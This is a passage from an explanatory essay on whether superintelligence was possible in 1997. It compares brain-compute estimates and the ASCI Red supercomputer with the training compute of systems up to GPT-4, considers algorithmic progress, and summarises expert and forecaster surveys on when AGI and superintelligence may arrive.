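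By Moravec's conversion, 100 MIPS matches a housefly's 100,000 neurons. That much computing power was enough for the Navlab vehicle to follow roads, and similar power let the Sphinx II program recognise several thousand spoken words. In 1996 a theorem-proving program, running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. A slow machine could therefore do better than any human at one narrow task, but none of these systems came close to ability in practically every field.

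### Training GPT-4 on ASCI Red

The brain estimates cover only the speed needed to run a mind. Training takes far more computing, because a computer has to run the system on many examples and adjust it each time. Carlsmith cites a 2015 image-recognition program that takes about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

At full speed, ASCI Red could have done about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a year (1.5 × 10¹² per second for 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds). The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken ASCI Red about 440,000 years. Epoch AI based this estimate on the chips OpenAI used and how long the training took, and labels it "low-precision", but even if it is three times too high, ASCI Red would still have needed almost 150,000 years.

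The same sum works for other systems in Epoch AI's data.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on ASCI Red at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a network for learning sequences | 1997 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 21 seconds |
| AlexNet, an image classifier | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 days |
| Seq2Seq, a translation system | 2014 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 14 months |
| AlphaGo Lee, a Go program | 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 40 years |
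| GPT-3, a language model | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 6,500 years |
| GPT-4, a language model | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 440,000 years |

LSTM had the largest training run of the 1990s for which Epoch AI has an estimate. Training IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon (1992) took 1.8 × 10¹³ operations, and training LeNet-5, a 1998 program that read handwritten digits, took 2.8 × 10¹². A 100-MIPS personal computer could have done the LSTM run in under four days. ASCI Red could have done 1.5 million times as much computation in a year, but supercomputers of that class were being used for physics.

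Many people date the modern boom in AI from AlexNet's success in 2012. ASCI Red could have trained AlexNet in days, given the right program and about a million labelled photographs. The times in the table are underestimates, because no real program runs a supercomputer at its full rated speed. Even so, one machine in 1997 was probably fast enough to train the best image recognition system of 2012, though it was far too slow for the language models that came after.

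A forecaster in 1997 would also have had little reason to expect the gap to close as soon as it did. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compute used in the final training runs of 123 notable systems. Up to 2010, that compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with improvements in chips. From about 2010 it doubled about every six months, and from late 2015 large companies also began much bigger runs. The early trend rests on only 19 systems, and the researchers allow for each estimate being wrong by a factor of two. Training compute had to double about 39 times to get from LSTM to GPT-4. At 21 months per doubling, a run the size of GPT-4's would have come in about 2067.

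It came 44 years sooner, and training runs of that size have since become routine. By the end of 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than twenty a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

### When the hardware arrived

Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach his lower estimate between 2004 and 2008, and his upper one between 2015 and 2024. The earlier date in each pair assumes that computer speed doubles every 12 months, and the later one every 18. Reaching the lower estimate required a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings. Counting from December 1997, these would end around the start of 2004 or of 2007, so his 2008 was slightly late. The upper estimate required a 67,000-fold increase, or about sixteen doublings, which would end around the start of 2014 or of 2022. His dates of 2015 and 2024 fit the unrounded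 product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which takes a little over seventeen doublings, so he probably worked them out before rounding.

These forecasts were very accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower threshold in the first half of 2005, and TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) lists it at 1.37 × 10¹⁴ on the Linpack test. IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ on the same test in 2018, with 1.22 × 10¹⁷ in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). China's Sunway TaihuLight had already passed 10¹⁷ in theoretical peak speed in 2016. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku had exceeded even the unrounded figure, at about 4 × 10¹⁷. Between ASCI Red and Summit, the top speed doubled about every 15 months, halfway between Bostrom's two assumptions.

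In a second forecast, *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) predicted that computers would reach 10¹⁷ operations per second before 2019. Bostrom started from IBM's plan for a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations per second in about 2005 and assumed a cautious doubling time of two years. He was a little lucky that the forecast came true. IBM's machine, Blue Gene/L, had less than a third of the planned speed at the end of 2005, but later progress was faster than he assumed, and the two errors cancelled out.

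Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade, and by his estimate they were. He cared more about cheap machines, because he thought artificial minds would make economic sense only once the hardware for one cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. In 2020 a $10,000 chip, Nvidia's V100, ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the price still had to fall by a factor of ten. Moravec had become more cautious by 2009. He thought that costs had been falling more slowly since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another twenty or thirty years, though Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown.

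The hardware arrived roughly on time, but superintelligence did not. In 2015, Grace converted Moravec's estimate to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and found that this much computing cost about $3 an hour. She concluded that if Moravec was right about the brain, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have started. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the record speed has since risen to 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 22 times Bostrom's upper estimate.

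Raw speed at the level of the old estimates for the brain is not sufficient for superintelligence. Supercomputers alone don't establish this, because they mostly simulate physics, and perhaps they were fast enough but nobody used them for AI. Bostrom thought AI laboratories might get such machines up to ten years late, but that delay is now over. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips. Even if each had been no faster than a V100, together they would have run at 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, well beyond both estimates.

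Hardware still matters. Moravec's broader claim, that AI improves as fast as AI researchers get better machines, fits the years since 2010 quite well. The shortage of computing power in 1997 remains a good reason to think superintelligence was out of reach that year, but it isn't conclusive, since some researchers argue that better programs could have worked with far less computing power.

Bostrom treated software as a separate problem. He expected programmers to copy the brain's methods of learning, and made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand those methods well enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012. In notes he added to the paper in 2005 and 2008, he reported no major breakthrough in general AI. The 2008 note came almost three years after Blue Gene/L had passed his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. In it, he also corrected a common reading of the paper.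 He had set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, but all things considered he gave it less than a 50% chance.

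## Could better software have made up the difference in 1997?

Better software probably could not have made up the difference, though it can make up for a lot of missing hardware. A modern chess program on an ordinary computer of the mid-1990s plays about as well as Kasparov did. But for superintelligence, someone would have had to invent a far more general program and train it on the machines of the time. The learning programs of 1997 were tiny, and the methods behind today's language models would have shown little of their advantage on such slow computers.

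### What learning programs could do

A neural network consists of simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, usually by backpropagation, which works back from each error to find how much every weight contributed to it. Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked fine for networks of up to a few thousand units, but training time tended to rise dramatically beyond that. Backpropagation also requires someone to supply the right answer for every output, which is rarely possible outside well-defined tasks.

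Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together, can work without being given the right answers. But nobody had explained how it could produce everything people learn. Bostrom suspected that the brain uses only two or three learning rules and that scientists were close to knowing them. He was more worried about the network's starting structure. Genes lay out part of the brain before birth, and neuroscientists didn't know how much of that layout a machine would have to copy.

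Some small networks worked very well. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. One version had 80 units between its inputs and outputs, and about 16,000 weights. After 1.5 million practice games, it lost to one of the world's best players by one point over 40 games. Backgammon suited this approach because a computer can play itself as many times as needed, and every game has a clear winner. Science and social skills, which a superintelligence would also need, offer neither advantage.

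Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, or long short-term memory, in 1997. Earlier networks tended to lose information from more than a few steps back, while the LSTM could retain it for over a thousand steps. The tests were artificial puzzles. In one, a network with 93 weights learned to add two marked numbers in a long list after about 74,000 examples. Nearly twenty years later, Google's translation service ran on large LSTMs. So at least one important idea was available in 1997, but it took until the 2010s to produce major practical results.

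LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun's group published in 1998, had 60,000 weights. It learned from 60,000 small images of handwritten digits and misread about 1% of new ones. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, almost three million times as many.

Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which went on sale in 1997, was one of the first dictation programs that could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer. It chose the most likely words based on their sound and how often words follow one another, which doesn't require understanding what the speaker means.

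Software in 1997 had much less data to learn from than it does now, though the shortage of text was not hopeless. The British National Corpus, a standard research collection, held 100 million words. By 1998, the prototype of Google's search engine had gathered 24 million web pages, about 148 gigabytes. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words about four characters long. Those pages held at most 37 billion tokens, and fewer without the formatting code, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion. Labelled photographs were scarcer. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million of them, which researchers assembled only in the late 2000s by collecting pictures from the web and paying people online to label them.

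### How little hardware might be enough

Some researchers think a human-level mind could run on very modest hardware, perhaps a single graphics card from a 2023 gaming computer. Their argument starts from the same multiplication as Bostrom's estimate of the brain, with lower numbers. Bostrom assumed a hundred signals a second at each synapse. Later evidence suggests an average of between 0.1 and 1. With 10¹⁴ synapses and one operation per signal, the brain needs at most

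10¹⁴ × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁴

operations per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090 card manages 8.3 × 10¹³.

Software also wouldn't need to copy the brain signal by signal. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly with far less work than it takes to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, the Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 MHz, and imitating it perfectly took a 3,000 MHz computer, but programs that imitated it well enough to play the games ran on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s. If a similar shortcut exists for the brain, the requirement might fall by another factor of a hundred, to 10¹² operations per second, though the hundred is a guess that isn't based on any measurement.

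Memory might not be an obstacle either. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge that a language model has, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities. A compressed language model with as much of that knowledge as one person might take up about 10¹⁰ bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on the graphics card.

This argument is the best case for 1997. ASCI Red, the fastest computer that year, ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second and had over a hundred times the necessary memory. If every step of the argument is right, it could have run a human-level mind slightly faster than real time.

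Critics dispute the low estimates. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and graphics cards are built for dense grids of numbers, so a card imitating a brain would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. One estimate that allows for this comes to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Another critic thinks that learning, unlike using what the brain already knows, takes about a thousand operations per second at each synapse, which also gives 10¹⁷. Both estimates match Bostrom's upper figure and are far beyond what ASCI Red could do.

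Even if the low estimates were right, the program would still have to learn. People need about twenty years to become competent engineers. If a program learned as much per operation as a person does, and needed 10¹² operations per second to keep pace with one, ASCI Red would take about thirteen years to train it. Training that began in June 1997, when the machine reached the top of the supercomputer rankings, would have finished in 2010. A program might learn faster, but it would then have to learn more efficiently than the brain in addition to matching its thinking.

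Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, has given an even lower estimate of the hardware needed. Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed in writing how much people could get out of existing computers by improving only the programs. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually get AGI onto a home computer from 1995. In the next sentence, Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether getting fairly close would take "a hundred years or a thousand years", but people often leave this out when they repeat the remark about 1995.

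With that sentence included, the remark is evidence against superintelligence in 1997, because it concerns the best program that people could ever write and puts that program at least a century away. The 286 is also too slow to handle live video, which takes several operations on every pixel of every frame. It can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems very little for everything an adult knows.

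### New programs on old machines

Chess gives the most direct test of what newer software can do on old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang*, from August 2020, describes 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, played slowed-down copies of itself and some older programs. Kasparov's rating was about 2850 when he lost to Deep Blue. Stockfish dropped to that level when slowed to 68 million instructions per second, slightly less than the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486 chip from 1994.

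Moravec had thought an ordinary computer would need about 44,000 times that speed to keep up with Deep Blue. Much of that difference is because Deep Blue relied on speed and used fairly simple methods. Stockfish's advantage over the better chess programs for home computers was two to three orders of magnitude at most, or roughly ten years of hardware progress.

A follow-up from July 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured speeds on old chips and moved the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov to 1997. Chess programs of the time didn't do this on home computers until about 2006. The true date may be even earlier than 1997. According to the follow-up, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searches 6,200 positions a second. Tournament players have about three minutes a move, enough time to search 1.1 million positions, and Stockfish has a rating of about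 3,200 at that number in the follow-up's results. These ratings come from games between programs, so the comparison with Kasparov is loose.

The gain from better software shrinks on very slow machines. When Stockfish's computing power was repeatedly halved, starting from a fast computer, it lost 325 rating points in total over the first seven halvings and 1,074 over the next five. Neural-network chess programs lost even more on old chips, which may not be able to run the larger networks at all.

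Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules fit on a page and the program needs to know nothing else about the world. A similar experiment used SAT problems, which ask whether a long list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three programs from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer and three from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, allowing 15 minutes per problem. The two sets of programs solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better programs helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

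*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews that experiment and others like it. The results vary a lot. Programs for linear programming, a method of planning with limited resources, became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. But in a survey of over a hundred families of algorithms, only 30–43% had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, and many had barely improved.

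In one test, in 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading neural network that LeCun's group had published in 1989. He kept it the same size but used modern training techniques, and it made 60% fewer errors. Thirty-three years of ideas had made a very small network much better at reading digits, but had not given it any general ability.

A language model can also run on a computer from the late 1990s. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes running one on a Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory, which the company bought on eBay for £118.88. TechSpot gives the computer's speed as 350 MHz, which makes it a 1998 model. EXO Labs had to compile the program with 26-year-old software.

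| Model size (weights) | Tokens per second | Time for a 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39.31 | 2.5 seconds |
| 15 million | 1.03 | 97 seconds |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimated) | 3 hours |

Hackaday's *Modern AI On Vintage Hardware* (2025) called the speed respectable, which is fair for the smallest model, but that model can only write very simple children's stories. The billion-weight model, which can answer questions, doesn't fit in the machine's memory. EXO Labs estimated its speed by testing one piece of the model and how fast the disk could supply the rest.

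### Running a program is the easy part

EXO Labs ran finished models, and training them on the same machine would have been far harder. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the Pentium II was doing 20 to 30 million useful operations a second. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and a common rule of thumb is to train on twenty tokens per weight. For the 15-million-weight model, that comes to

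6 × 15 million × 300 million = 2.7 × 10¹⁶

operations, or nearly thirty years on the Pentium II. The smallest model would take a few days. But its training text was a set of simple stories that OpenAI's much larger models had written for the purpose, and nobody in 1997 had a large model to write them.

Discovering the method takes even more computing, because researchers have to train many networks that fail. Yudkowsky told Ngo that for a long time a big neural network "just wouldn't work", however much computing people gave it. In networks with more than a few layers, the error signals sent back by backpropagation either died away or grew out of control. A 2006 technique trained the layers one at a time before adjusting them all together. Yudkowsky credits it with drawing attention to the problem and starting modern deep learning. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film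 ratings, began the same year, and neural networks were still not prominent among the solutions.

Ngo was not convinced that there had been such a break, and thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously over many decades. On either account, researchers in 1997 were a long way from modern methods. The accounts differ on whether faster computers alone would have got them there sooner.

### How many years of progress were missing?

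Ho and colleagues measured how fast the methods for training language models improve. They used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same news and Wikipedia text. A model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts the next token. It falls as the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D, increase:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues treated better methods as multiplying N and D by factors that grow every year. If a new model with one million weights predicts as well as an old one with ten million, its effective size is ten million.

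Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the amount of training data, so gains in effective model size and effective data multiply. If better methods doubled effective size every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. This is close to the actual estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

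At that pace, better methods could in theory close the gap between ASCI Red and GPT-4. Cutting the training time from 440,000 years to one would take about 19 halvings, since 2¹⁹ is roughly 520,000. At eight months each, 19 halvings take 12 to 13 years, and the confidence interval gives a range of 7 to 22 years.

To train a model as good as GPT-4 on ASCI Red in a year, researchers in 1997 would have needed methods from about 38 years later, around 2035. The 440,000-year figure already assumes GPT-4's own methods, which date from about 2022. Researchers would therefore have needed every advance between 1997 and 2022, plus another 12 or 13 years of progress, to train a model that was not superintelligent.

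With the methods of 2022, ASCI Red running at full speed for a year could have trained a model with about 650 million weights on 13 billion tokens. The web of 1998 probably held enough text. The result would have been comparable to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which wrote fluent paragraphs but soon became incoherent. It would have astonished people in 1997, but it would have been far from matching the best human minds in practically every field.

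Even 38 years may be too few, because the halving may not apply to small training runs. The trend Ho and colleagues estimated implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they never directly observed a gain that large. They warn that their results are not compelling evidence that extremely small models could ever match much larger ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to modern models, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested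 brought the total to about 76-fold.

Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large training runs. The most important change was the transformer, a 2017 design that lets a model compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing as transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. With the other improvements included, the total gain at that scale is about 3,360-fold, compared with perhaps 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ operations.

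The figures for 2023 are uncertain. The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They also left out methods such as training models to reason at length before answering. Another estimate is that this training is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, but reasoning at length makes models much slower to run, which would have been a serious problem on the machines of 1997.

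The small-scale result matters more for 1997, when even the largest known training run used about 300 times fewer than 10¹⁶ operations. At that scale, the best ideas of the next quarter-century would have helped much less than they did later. Their value would also have been hard to recognise. Ho and colleagues note that older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the transformer at small scales. Someone who thought of the transformer in 1997 might well have tried it on a workstation, found it no better than an LSTM and given up.

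### Sudden jumps and secret projects

Technologies occasionally leap far ahead of their trend. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, some 3,400 times its own weight, when the best chemical explosives were less than twice as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts searched history for such jumps and found about ten events that put a technology more than a century ahead of its earlier rate of progress on some measure. These cases show that a leap of 38 years is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary technology jumps, because AI Impacts looked for likely cases.

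AI researchers had been looking for general methods since the 1950s, and anyone who succeeded stood to make a great deal of money. An idea that valuable rarely goes undiscovered for decades when people could have found it. Wheeled suitcases did become common only many decades after people had both wheels and suitcases, but few people were trying to improve suitcases. An overlooked program for superintelligence would also have needed several separate advances, in learning methods, network design and training data.

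Nothing published by 1997 suggested a way to build superintelligence that a government could have pursued in secret, and AI researchers had not stopped publishing as they might have if such a project had begun. The atomic bomb shows that a secret project can beat public expectations, but that project started from published science. German chemists reported the splitting of uranium in early 1939, and physicists around the world quickly saw that a bomb might be possible. The secrecy also drew attention when, in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on the subject and wrote to warn Stalin.

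Codebreaking agencies are a better comparison, since they also work with mathematics and computers. In December 1997 the British agency GCHQ revealed that its staff had invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s, about four years before academics published the same system. IBM and America's National Security Agency knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers, by 1974, about sixteen years before outside researchers published it. Secret groups can therefore get well ahead, but both discoveries needed little more than a few clever people, and even sixteen years is less than half of 38 years.

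A secret project that used methods like GPT-4's would have needed an impossible amount of hardware. Bostrom mentions a government supercomputer whose price works out to $47 million for each ASCI Red's worth of speed. At that rate, the 440,000 ASCI Reds' worth needed to train GPT-4 in a year would have cost about $21 trillion, more than twice the annual output of the American economy. An intelligence agency could perhaps have hidden the few billion dollars' worth of computers needed to match the brain by Moravec's estimate, but it would still have needed a program that nobody knew how to write.

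No one has acted since 1997 as if a superintelligence existed. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for AI systems that were well short of superintelligence. It would have had little reason to buy them if the US government had already owned a superintelligence for 28 years.

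## What have surveys of experts found?

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly put the median year for human-level AI between 2040 and 2061. Few asked when superintelligence would arrive, but researchers' estimates of the time needed to get there from human-level AI suggest about twenty years. A mid-2026 survey of American national security specialists found much earlier medians of 2032 for AGI and 2038 for superintelligence. All these dates depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. In 2023, for example, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines doing every task but 2116 for machines doing every occupation.

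### Polls at conferences

After Michie's 1972 poll, the next one that Müller and Bostrom discuss took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College fifty years after the workshop there that launched the field. The audience voted, and it included every living participant of that workshop, other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. One question was about the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 votes, 50 were for "more than 50 years" and 50 for "never". Only nine were for 25 years or less, or by 2031.

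The wording probably made the audience look more sceptical than it was, because "every other aspect" of intelligence could include emotion or a sense of humour. On another question, about when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, only 15 of 110 voters said never.

People who attend conferences on building general AI were more hopeful. In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at one such conference, though the response rate is unknown. Respondents gave even odds of a machine passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom polled a similar group and got 35 replies, a response rate of 41%. The respondents' median year for human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

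### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom wanted to survey a wider range of people, so they sent a short online form to four groups. They used the weaker definition of HLMI, which only requires a machine to be able to carry out most professions. They asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to name the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

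| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
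| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The combined median of 2040 is misleading. Only the AGI group had a median of 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The AGI group had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the replies, so it strongly influenced the combined figure. A few people belonged to more than one group and were counted once in each.

The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Seven respondents (4%) said the probability would never reach 50%, and 28 (16.5%) said it would never reach 90%. Counting them would move the median year for 90% past 2075. The averages were much later than the medians (2081 for a 50% probability) because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and some people chose very distant ones.

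### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts instead invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever they thought about general AI. Its first survey, in 2016, got 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. In the summer of 2022 it invited a random half of the researchers who had published at two big machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people replied, or 17%. In October 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. Grace and colleagues published the 2022 and 2023 surveys together in a journal in October 2025, when the newest forecasts were already two years old.

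Under the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task, the median forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey, about fourteen months later. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The wider range of invitations in 2023 doesn't explain the drop, since respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave almost the same date as the others.

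The year by which researchers gave HLMI a ten per cent chance of arriving moved much less. It was 2025 in the first survey, 2029 in the second and 2027 in the third, always within about nine years of the survey.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Someone who has seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years should expect the rest to take another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042, fairly close to the direct answer for HLMI. Most respondents said progress had sped up during their careers, so the constant pace this method assumes is probably too slow. But the method covers only the areas respondents work in, and nobody knows how many of those have to reach human level before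 machines can do everything.

### Superforecasters, a standing panel and security officials

Researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a four-month contest in 2022, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI and in nuclear and biological risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2060 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

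In one question, superforecasters and experts estimated when "advanced AI" would exist. This meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out, answer questions in many expert fields, solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives medians of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Only nine AI specialists answered, and their median was also 2046.

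The superforecasters and experts also estimated the chance that Bostrom would declare that AGI exists. The superforecasters said 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. The experts said 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or so, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence of how well they forecast on technical questions or over decades.

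The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, also runs a standing panel of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. Assuming it does, they gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in about 2057. The question also depends on panellists agreeing that AGI exists, which could happen well after it arrives. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, three years earlier than the experts. In 2022 their forecast had been fourteen years later than the experts', though the two questions used different thresholds.

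In the newest survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American national security specialists when they expect superintelligence, a question few other surveys have included. They sent 350 invitations and got 111 replies (32%) between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most respondents had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

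Respondents' median forecast was 2032 for "AGI-like" systems, which have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and 2038 for "ASI-like" systems, which significantly surpass humans in all domains. Twenty respondents said the step from AGI-like to ASI-like systems would never happen. In written comments, several rejected the terms altogether, and one argued that companies define AGI in ways that create hype for investment.

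| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Milestone | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | Nobel-quality research | – | 2045 | – |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 (41%) | human-level machine intelligence | – | 2050 | – |
| Four groups, 2012/13 | 170 (31%) | HLMI, weaker definition | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 | – |
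| | | FAOL | 2036 | 2138 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| | | FAOL | 2050 | 2164 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2110 (80%) |
| | | FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | 2843 (80%) |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 32–34 | "advanced AI" | 2035 (5%) | 2060 | 2120 (95%) |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 23–24 | "advanced AI" | 2029 (5%) | 2046 | 2097 (95%) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | – | AGI, if it comes by 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |
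| US security specialists, 2026 | 111 (32%) | AGI-like systems | – | 2032 | – |
| | | ASI-like systems | – | 2038 | – |

A percentage beside a figure means that the surveyors or a later analyst published the year for that probability instead of the 10% or 90% year. The two 80% years for 2023 come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalyses the AI Impacts data.

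### From human level to superintelligence

Almost all these dates are for machines at or near human level. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and estimate how likely it was that a machine would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

Grace and colleagues asked a similar question about AI "vastly better" than humans in all professions. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. In 2016, the median for thirty years was 50%.

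Drawing a straight line between the two points gives a rough median lag. It is about 19 years for Müller and Bostrom's respondents and 24 for the AI Impacts ones. The security specialists of 2026 expected a much shorter lag, with a median of five years. (Their median dates are six years apart, because the median of everyone's gaps needn't equal the gap between the medians.)

These answers suggest that most AI researchers did not expect a very fast intelligence explosion but didn't dismiss it. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly right, the median answer was about an even chance.

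The lag can be combined with a date for HLMI to get a rough date for superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom's medians were a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within another thirty years. Multiplying them gives

0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375

or at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070. It is "at least" because HLMI might arrive in, say, 2050 and still lead to superintelligence by 2070. With straight lines drawn between the medians, such cases add about 14 percentage points, for a total of about 51%. The same method gives a 10% chance of superintelligence by about 2036.

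Estimates vary a lot depending on which experts are surveyed. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2050, and a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Together, these imply at least a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2080. The medians from the 2023 AI Impacts survey imply at least a 30% chance by 2077.

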